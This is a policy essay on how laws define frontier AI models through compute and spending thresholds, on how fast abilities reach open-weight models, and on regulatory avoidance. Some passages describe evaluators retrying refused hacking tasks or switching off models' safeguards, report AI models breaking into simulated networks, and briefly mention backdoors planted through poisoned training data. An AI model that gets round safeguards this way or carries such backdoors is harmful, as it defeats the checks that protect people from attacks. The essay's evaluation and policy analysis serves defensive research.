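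They also argue that many risks don't come from any single model. A company might let a spy steal the design of a powerful new algorithm, or abolish the committee meant to check its safety decisions. It might run hundreds of small models together to get results none could produce alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, whose products can suddenly become risky because of a failure elsewhere in the business. They contrast this with medicines, which regulators can approve one at a time because a drug doesn't usually change after it leaves the factory.

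The California Report, published three weeks earlier, was less favourable to rules that depend on the developer. Bommasani and colleagues cited DeepSeek as proof that a small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model. They also repeated Bommasani's earlier objection that a headcount test could miss leading laboratories and catch large companies for which AI is a sideline.

This is a good objection to counting employees, but a weaker one to counting money spent on AI. The sample wording would exclude a large manufacturer unless it spent $1 billion on advanced general models, and it would cover a laboratory with few staff and enormous computing bills. DeepSeek is a harder case. It put the cost of V3's final training run at less than $6 million, excluding chips, salaries and earlier experiments, and its total annual spending isn't public. If that total was below $1 billion,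 the sample wording would have excluded DeepSeek, even though the California Report placed one of its models at the frontier.

A lower spending limit would cover more companies that build dangerous models on small budgets, but also more firms whose models pose little danger. No limit can separate the two groups completely, because spending, like compute, measures what goes into a model rather than how dangerous it is. Spending rules are also slow to cover a newcomer that achieves a lot with little money, the kind of company regulators would most want to know about. They work best for duties that concern the whole company, such as security and whistleblower protection, and less well for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

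The American frontier laws apply their financial tests only to developers above the compute threshold, so their stricter tiers cover fewer companies than either test alone would. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording, by contrast, would cover a company that spent $20 billion on models just below 10^26 FLOP. Legislators who worry more about missing a dangerous developer could cover any company that meets either test.

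### Who may move the line

Since every threshold goes out of date, much depends on who can change it and how quickly.

| Law | Who can change the threshold | What they can change | Required review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or member governments object | The compute figure, up or down, and the benchmarks and indicators that supplement it | No fixed interval for this threshold |
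| California's SB 53 | The state legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Any part of the definitions | Recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Commerce Department | The compute, revenue and spending figures, upwards only | At least every two years |

The EU's procedure is the most flexible. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can also consider other criteria listed in the AI Act, such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered businesses there use it. The Joint Research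 Centre has studied this kind of "reach" as well as compute.

People disagree about whether the Commission should raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would match the American laws and exempt models such as Llama 3.1 405B, which newer models have long overtaken. It would also let the AI Office concentrate on fewer companies. But the current threshold probably already misses three of the California Report's eight frontier models, and a higher one would miss more.

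Under the EU's rules, wrongly including a model is also easier to correct than wrongly leaving one out. A provider above the threshold that deserves an exemption has the evidence and the motive to ask for one, but if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the Commission has to discover the danger itself. This is a reason to keep the threshold fairly low and decide exemptions quickly, provided the AI Office has enough staff.

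California's approach is slower. The Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, considering how early and how easily developers can tell whether the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. The California Report had raised the same practical questions. But only the legislature can change the definitions. Statutes have more democratic authority than agency regulations and are harder to challenge in court, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, but they take much more effort to amend.

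The FRONTIER Act's procedure is flawed because the U.S. House of Representatives text allows the Commerce Department to raise the thresholds but not to lower them. The bill requires the department to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when it does so. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, because they allow developers to build dangerous models with less compute. If researchers showed that models trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could help someone build a weapon, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

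The restriction gives small developers some assurance that an agency won't suddenly extend the law to them. Congress could have protected them in other ways, such as by keeping the revenue test while letting the compute figure fall. The bill also doesn't let the department replace compute with a different measure. Bommasani and colleagues had advised legislators to allow changes to the measure as well as the number.

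### Is "foundation model" easier to define?

A standard for all foundation models still has to define a foundation model, though it doesn't need to define the frontier. The FRONTIER Act does this without numbers. Its definition resembles Stanford's but adds the condition that the model was designed for general output. Most people would agree that it includes GPT-3 and excludes a program that only recognises number plates. It is less clear whether it includes a model trained on all of medicine, or a small language model that can translate, summarise and answer simple questions but does none of them well.

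In an April 2025 consultation, the European Commission suggested 10^22 FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose. The final guidelines, published in July, raised this to 10^23. One of the Commission's examples, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would normally have counted as general-purpose under the draft but not under the final version.

The lower boundary is also partly arbitrary, and algorithmic progress will affect it too, as developers learn to make versatile models with less than 10^23 FLOP. But it should last longer than a frontier threshold because it is meant to separate general models from specialised ones, and a model's range of uses doesn't shrink when a competitor releases something better. If cheaper chips bring hundreds more general models above the line, the rule is working as intended. However, the definition doesn't help in deciding which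 of those models could be dangerous.

### What would settle the matter

Researchers could measure how well each definition works by running the same tests for dangerous capabilities on a large sample of models from both sides of the proposed line, including small and open-weight ones. Each model should have the tools and reasoning time that a determined attacker could afford, or the tests would repeat the mistake of ignoring inference compute.

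Suppose the researchers found 40 models above the line, of which ten were dangerous, and 400 below it, of which five were dangerous. The line would catch two-thirds of the dangerous models, and three-quarters of the models it covered would be harmless. People could still disagree about whether these known error rates were acceptable, because some worry more about needless audits and others about missed dangers. The researchers could then compare these rates with those for a spending limit, a one-year lag or a different compute threshold.

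Repeating the exercise every year would show how quickly each definition goes out of date. If a compute threshold kept catching most of the dangerous models for several years, its simplicity would be a strong reason to keep it. If the share it caught fell from two-thirds to one-third in a year, legislators would do better to use a much lower threshold as a first filter and use capability tests to decide which models get the strictest duties.

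Nobody has the data to do this properly yet. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and testers concentrate on the leading models, so there is least evidence about models just below the threshold. The AI Office is better placed to start than any American regulator because it can also demand records about models below its upper threshold.

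## Whether dangerous capabilities stay with the largest models

The protection a frontier-only standard gives depends on the capability lag between the largest models and smaller ones. Researchers have measured this lag for many general skills and for hacking, but there is much less public evidence about biology.

Open-weight models usually gain an ability before small models do. Many open-weight models are far too large for a home computer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A criminal can rent such chips, but the rental company might identify the customer. Once a model that runs on a gaming computer has the same ability, someone can use it without anyone else knowing.

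### How abilities reach smaller models

Better data, model designs and training methods keep reducing the computing power developers need to get the same result. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months, and using 10^23 FLOP after a little under four years. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implied a fall of about 2.8-fold a year, but it covered language modelling alone, so comparing the two doesn't show that progress has accelerated.

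Individual models roughly fit this pattern. According to a data table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released less than seven months later, took about 5.8 × 10^24, or 86 times less. The two score almost the same, 147 and 148, on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

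The comparison with Grok 4 makes the difference look unusually large, because OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also labels the compute estimates for both American models speculative. Even so, Kimi K2.5 and two other Chinese open-weight models from the same winter, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, are below both the European and American thresholds.

Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, which saves a developer much of the work of discovering good answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them from its own R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The same small model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. Distillation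 may work less well for some dangerous tasks than for mathematics, because those tasks require specialised facts and a small model has less room to store them.

Fine-tuning can add abilities without a new base model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that both have the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stages of training. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on the hacking benchmark CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On another hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

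The ExploitBench result is more informative than the CyberGym result. CyberGym gives a model a description of an old software flaw, and the model must write code that makes the program crash. Epoch AI suspected in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that leading models had already come close to CyberGym's maximum score. ExploitBench requires a model to turn a flaw into a working attack, and leading models still differ widely on it.

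An open-weight release makes an existing ability available to everyone, and the model's built-in safeguards may do little to limit it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, the safeguards hardly hindered the testers. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, the testers tried again a few times.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack with no stated criminal purpose. Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, which it gave only to selected security partners at first. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed the open release to complete safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at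 hacking.

Users can also get more from a weaker model by giving it tools or more computation. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a task requiring 10^26 FLOP of training for a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 for one that reasons longer and tries repeatedly. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours, though some of the gain may have come from getting a second try.

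Extra computation is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of about five to ten each year. An attacker can often choose between one expensive attempt with a strong model and many cheap attempts with a weaker one. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long hacking run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money would pay for about 71 DeepSeek attempts. More attempts help if the weaker model fails at random, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

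### How long the lag is

Epoch AI measured the general lag for each day from January to late May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

The average difference in score was 8 points. Epoch AI has found that the best models gain about 14 points a year, so the open-weight models were about seven months behind at that rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, published in October 2025, used the less strict comparison and found an average lag of three months.

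These figures probably understate the difference. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Leading companies also keep some of their most capable models to themselves, so outside comparisons can't include them.

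AISI tested hacking by giving models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption, and by having them attack simulated company networks from start to finish. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the narrow tasks, but on the networks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for models from 2025. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the lag in hacking is still shrinking.

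Models small enough for a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Developers fit these models, which have up to about 40 billion parameters, on the card by storing each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits each, 40 billion parameters take up 20 gigabytes. Lower precision doesn't necessarily reduce performance much. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits instead of 16 and still reproduced the developer's scores in science and mathematics.

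| What the researchers compared | Tests | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter comparison | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight and closed models | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
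| GLM-5.2 and leading US models | Mathematics, science, software and hacking | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models | Simulated company networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models | Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models on one gaming card and the best models, August 2025 | Two knowledge tests, a general index and users' preferences | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

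The consumer-hardware figure is the oldest in the table and didn't come from hacking tests. Epoch AI also warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks.

### Why the lag in danger may differ

A model can seem to have caught up with a much more capable one on a benchmark where most good models score near the top. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's unusually capable hacking model, a set of graduate-level science questions. They scored 91.4 and 92.9 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2.

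But many attackers don't need a model as good as Mythos Preview. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC largely blamed hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster and cheaper without giving them abilities beyond those of a typical attacker.

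The danger depends on the target as well as the model. A bank with good security may be vulnerable only to the newest models, while a small firm with outdated software may be vulnerable to models that were never at the frontier. The frontier laws mainly address catastrophes, but thousands of ordinary break-ins can also do a great deal of damage.

Lags are also hard to interpret when an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and a model must complete them all. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, its chance of completing the attack is 0.9^30, or about 4 per cent. At 99 per cent, the chance is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. A modest improvement at each step can therefore make a nearly harmless model dangerous, and an open-weight model that fails a long test today may be closer to passing than it appears.

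### What the hacking tests found

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimated it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. GLM-5.2 later kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

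In its June review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI distinguished finding a flaw in a program from writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program shouldn't allow. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90 per cent range of three to 13 months.

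The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organisations with access to Mythos Preview or similar help reported serious flaws at more than three times their 2025 rate. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that experts and other AI tools had already checked thoroughly.

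A startup called AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, part of what looked like a frontier ability had already spread. AISLE has a commercial interest in security tools, so the claim needs independent testing. Recognising a known flaw is easier than discovering it in a large program, and neither skill is enough to write an exploit. GLM-5.2's low score on ExploitBench is better evidence about exploit writing, and it suggests that this skill had not yet spread to open-weight models by the summer.

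The next jump came from OpenAI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with its fastest run taking just over five hours and about $50 of computing.

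The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models a head start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. With the safeguards off, the result is a poor guide to what the public versions of the models will do. But it is a reasonable guide to what an open-weight model of the same ability could do, since its users could remove the safeguards themselves.

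Other tests found a smaller but still considerable improvement. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates models, tested how well models could attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the most difficult group. The improvement in AISI's test looks larger partly because AISI counts only complete break-ins.

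The most serious hacking abilities of 2026 appeared first in a few leading closed models, which is good evidence for testing those models early. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which includes attacking well-protected targets without human help. OpenAI therefore tested its safeguards and security controls more heavily. Such measures are most useful before other developers can release a comparable model without them.

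### Biological models and faults in small models

Compute thresholds work well for hacking because the models best at it have also been leading general models, but the same may not be true of biology. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

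Biological models can lead their field with relatively little computing power. The Arc Institute openly released Evo 2, a model of DNA, in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. Multiplying these two numbers by six, the usual way to estimate training compute, gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is 22 times the biological threshold in the revoked order, but less than a quarter of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the general American thresholds. Evo 2's developers chose to train it without data on viruses that infect humans, animals and plants.

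A model like Evo 2 is less useful to a novice than a chatbot that can explain laboratory work, because the user still needs to know what to ask Evo 2 for and how to make the result in a laboratory. The greater worry is that a capable general model could operate the specialised one and explain the results. Testing either model alone might miss that danger.

Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 FLOP would cover Evo 2's level of compute but also bring in many ordinary language models. A separate threshold for models trained on biological data is more precise, and it fits Anderljung and colleagues' view that narrow but dangerous systems need their own rules.

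There is no good estimate of how many months open-weight models lag in dangerous biological knowledge. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The model may have weaker safeguards without being more helpful to someone trying to make a weapon.

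Some faults in small models have little to do with capability. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that poisoned training data could create a backdoor in small models once someone added clean, contrasting data.

### What a lag of several months is worth

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. The length of that time depends on whether open-weight models can repeat the leaps that leading models make.

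Mythos Preview reached selected organisations on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models were six to seven months behind, as Epoch AI found in October, one of them should have matched its hacking ability between early October and early November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models follow the trend at a constant distance, they will need another seven months, until May or June 2027. Using the full range of three to 13 months for Mythos Preview's lead, the date could fall anywhere from January to December 2027. On these assumptions, withholding Mythos Preview from the public delayed public access to comparable hacking ability by between six and 20 months.

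In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend. The intelligence agencies of the US, Britain and their closest partners had just called for urgent preparation, and Uren thought they no longer believed strong hacking abilities could be kept from malicious users. Over several years, this is probably right. But when he wrote in June, the best open-weight model scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so restricting the leading models still made a difference.

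That time helps only if people use it, and defenders have used some of it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Open-weight models also help with defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while responding to the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

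But defenders have a harder job in some respects. An official at the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Publishing a fix can also help an attacker work out the original flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. If prices kept falling at the rate Thompson found, the same attack would cost $100 to $200 a year later.

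Some legal duties are also too slow for a lag this short. The FRONTIER Act involves a wait of at least a year for verification organisations, and by then an open-weight model might already have the capability that worried legislators. Reporting dangerous incidents within 72 hours, storing model parameters securely and warning software makers early would be more useful in the months available.

The evidence therefore supports testing frontier models first, but not ignoring all the models below them. Frontier abilities reach the wider public mostly through the few best open-weight models, several of which are below the EU's upper threshold. Testing each of these before release would cover the most important route by which hacking abilities spread, and would require far fewer tests than examining every small foundation model in the same way.

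### What researchers should measure next

The most useful measurement would be the time between any model first completing a dangerous task and an open-weight model first completing it. Researchers should also measure this delay for models that run on a gaming computer. AISI could start with Zero Energy, which it knows the two Astra models can solve and GPT-5.6 Sol can't. It should remove the safeguards from the open-weight models, fine-tune the models for hacking and allow them as many attempts as a well-funded criminal could afford.

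If open-weight models took two years to solve Zero Energy, a frontier-only standard would have protected people for most of that time. If they took four months, the standard would need to produce results almost immediately, and legislators would have a stronger reason to test open-weight models too. Measuring the delay again after several leaps would also show whether open-weight models match them quickly or return to the slower trend.

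Researchers also need to know how quickly defenders can fix flaws during the lag between leading and open-weight models. They could record how many computers have been patched one, three and six months after a leading model finds a flaw. If most are patched before an open-weight model can exploit the flaw, the lag was long enough. If half are still vulnerable, a longer lag would help, but so would getting updates to users faster.

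Researchers could give groups of novices different models and measure how much each model helps them with harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for biological misuse. They should include specialised models and general models that can operate the specialised ones. If small models helped almost as much as the largest ones, a compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would be a poor defence against biological misuse, even if it worked well against hacking.

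## Whether a threshold invites developers to stay beneath it

Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 all took less compute to train than the European or American thresholds, but this doesn't show that their developers were avoiding the law. Efficient training saves money, and Chinese companies have had another reason to economise since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Regulatory arbitrage has to be deliberate, and it can take four forms:

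- **By model:** a developer keeps its training compute below the threshold, or builds on an existing model so that less of the compute counts.
- **By company:** a developer keeps its revenue or spending below a financial limit, perhaps by splitting up the business.
- **By category:** a developer describes a general model as a specialised one, or a new model as a modification of an old one.
- **By place:** a developer withholds a model from a country with strict rules, or operates from a country with weaker ones.

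Whether a developer gains by staying below a compute threshold depends on how much it would have to cut its training run. A company planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could get under the American threshold by cutting about 5 per cent. If Epoch AI is right that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, that cut would set the company back about ten days. A company planning 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut four-fifths of its run, which would set it back about 11 months. Few companies competing for the lead would accept such a delay to avoid publishing a safety framework. Developers somewhat behind the leaders, whose planned runs happen to fall near the threshold, have more reason to stay under it.

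### Building on an existing model

When a provider continues to train its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds up the compute. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this high limit lets most developers adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

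The 70-billion-parameter model described earlier took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit for anyone modifying it is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A hospital that fine-tuned it on a billion tokens of medical text would use 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^9, or 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1/15,000 of the original compute, so the hospital would not become a provider. A company that trained the model on another 6 trillion tokens would become a provider, because it would use about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40 per cent of the original. It would have to document only its own changes and the data it added.

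The one-third rule can leave a gap near the systemic-risk threshold. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company added only 22 per cent to the original compute, so it would not normally count as a provider. If the first company had done the extra training itself, it would have had to meet the stricter duties. The one-third figure is only a guide, and the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification had changed the model significantly.

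Oddly, the rule can also be stricter for modifiers when the original developer keeps its compute secret. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, its limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this would lower the limit from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so a company could become a provider after using about a sixtieth as much compute.

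The FRONTIER Act has no one-third rule. The U.S. House text counts later fine-tuning towards the threshold, so a model that used 9 × 10^25 FLOP in its first training run and another 2 × 10^25 in fine-tuning would be a frontier model. This closes the European gap but creates some uncertainty for small businesses. The bill covers anyone who has "trained" a frontier model, and it isn't clear whether that includes a business that lightly fine-tunes an open-weight model already above the threshold.

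Distillation is harder to deal with, because the smaller model can acquire abilities that someone else paid to develop. The European guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model, but count the compute a developer uses to generate private training data, including any data it later discards. That amount is usually small. Generating a trillion tokens with DeepSeek-V3 would take about 2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 7.4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2 per cent of what DeepSeek used to train it. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation.

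New York briefly took a stricter approach. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Hochul had already agreed on changes with the legislature. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendments removed the distillation provision.

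New York's rule for distilled models would have missed some important cases. Alpaca cost less than $600 to make, far below the rule's $5 million minimum. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model would have been exempt because it learned from R1, which took too little compute to count as a frontier model. A lower minimum would have covered more distilled models, but New York would then have needed a way to prove which model had produced a developer's training data.

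Developers can also shrink a model by removing parameters or storing them less precisely. As Maldonado points out, models with identical capabilities may then face different rules. Because this can happen when nobody is trying to avoid the law, deliberate avoidance is difficult to identify from a model's compute alone.

### Companies, labels and locations

Legislators have made it fairly hard for a company to avoid the financial thresholds by splitting itself up. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended New York law, like California's, counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold. The FRONTIER Act also groups affiliates, and it counts AI spending however a company records it. Because the bill uses a 36-month lookback period, a company would gain little by moving a large sale from December to January.

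The federal bill appears to contain one drafting mistake. It defines affiliates as companies connected by control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it might exclude a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. Congress could easily correct this. A bigger limitation is that an investor can fund most of a laboratory's work without controlling it, and the investor's revenue would then not count.

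Disputes over whether a model counts as general depend on how the law defines the term. The EU considers what a model can competently do. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the rules even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, but a developer can't exempt a versatile chatbot by marketing it as a medical assistant. The FRONTIER Act counts a model as a foundation model only if it is "designed for generality of output", which gives developers more room to argue about their intentions.

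Moving a company's headquarters usually does little to avoid regulation. The EU's duties apply to foreign providers that offer models in Europe. New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A foreign developer would generally have to leave these markets to avoid their laws.

### What AI companies have done

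Companies have withheld AI products from the EU, but the known cases have mostly involved other laws. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU until July 2023 while it answered questions from Ireland's data protection regulator. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2 that September barred developers based in the EU from using its multimodal versions. The compute threshold doesn't explain this choice, because the smaller of these versions had only 11 billion parameters and was far below the systemic-risk threshold, while Meta had made Llama 3.1 405B, which was well above it, available in Europe two months earlier. A more likely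 reason is a dispute over whether Meta could train models on Europeans' social media posts.

Some companies have also resisted the EU's code of practice. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* covered Meta's refusal in July 2025. Meta argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation. The Commission suggests that companies that have not signed the code compare their own measures with it and explain any gaps.

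xAI's choice is almost the reverse of what a simple theory of threshold avoidance would predict. It accepted the chapter written for the most capable models and rejected the two that concern every provider. The objection was to particular duties, and moving the threshold would not have removed it.

None of these cases shows a developer reducing a model's compute to escape a safety rule. GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP is below the American threshold, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, before California enacted the first of the state frontier laws. Developers may well start adjusting their plans as these laws take effect.

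### Evidence from other size thresholds

Employment law provides much better data. In France, many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a large cluster of firms with just under 50 employees. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47 and 2 per cent of firms with 52.

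In their model, a firm that would otherwise employ 52 people loses little profit by stopping at 49, so it does so if the duties would cost more than that. A firm that would otherwise employ 200 would lose far more, so it accepts the duties. They estimated from the distribution of firm sizes that the rules raised costs by as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. But at exactly 50 employees, the estimated extra cost was only about a fifth of one worker's annual pay. A fairly small cost can evidently make firms cluster below a limit if it is easy to stay there.

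Much of the clustering may have come from firms under-reporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted workers from payroll records instead of the totals firms declared in their tax returns, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring too few employees rose from about 50 to 70 per cent around the threshold. Firms were much more likely to have a works council once they declared 50 employees, but hardly any more likely once they actually had 50. Firms that under-reported their size grew about as fast as those that didn't.

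These findings make the economic cost of the French rules uncertain. Garicano and colleagues put it at 3.4 per cent of national income, assuming that wages can't fully adjust, and obtained similar results with payroll data. Their method relies heavily on the lower number of firms at all sizes above the threshold, so it doesn't depend only on the spike. Gourio and Roys (2014) estimated that removing the rules would raise output per worker by slightly under 0.3 per cent.

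In Chile, firms that employ 20 or more women must provide childcare. *Men women and capital* (2025) found strong evidence that manufacturers avoided this duty by employing only 18 or 19. The clustering was strongest in the latest period, after the rules and their enforcement became stricter. Better enforcement can therefore increase avoidance, because a company that can't ignore a duty has more reason to stay below the threshold.

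The comparison between French manufacturers and AI developers has limits. Garicano and colleagues studied about 200,000 manufacturing firms, while only a few dozen developers train models near the AI thresholds. A small manufacturer may be content with 49 employees for years, but an AI company that stops at 10^26 FLOP will fall behind competitors that continue. However, the company can keep improving its models through better methods without using more compute, so staying below the threshold is less of a disadvantage than it would be for a manufacturer.

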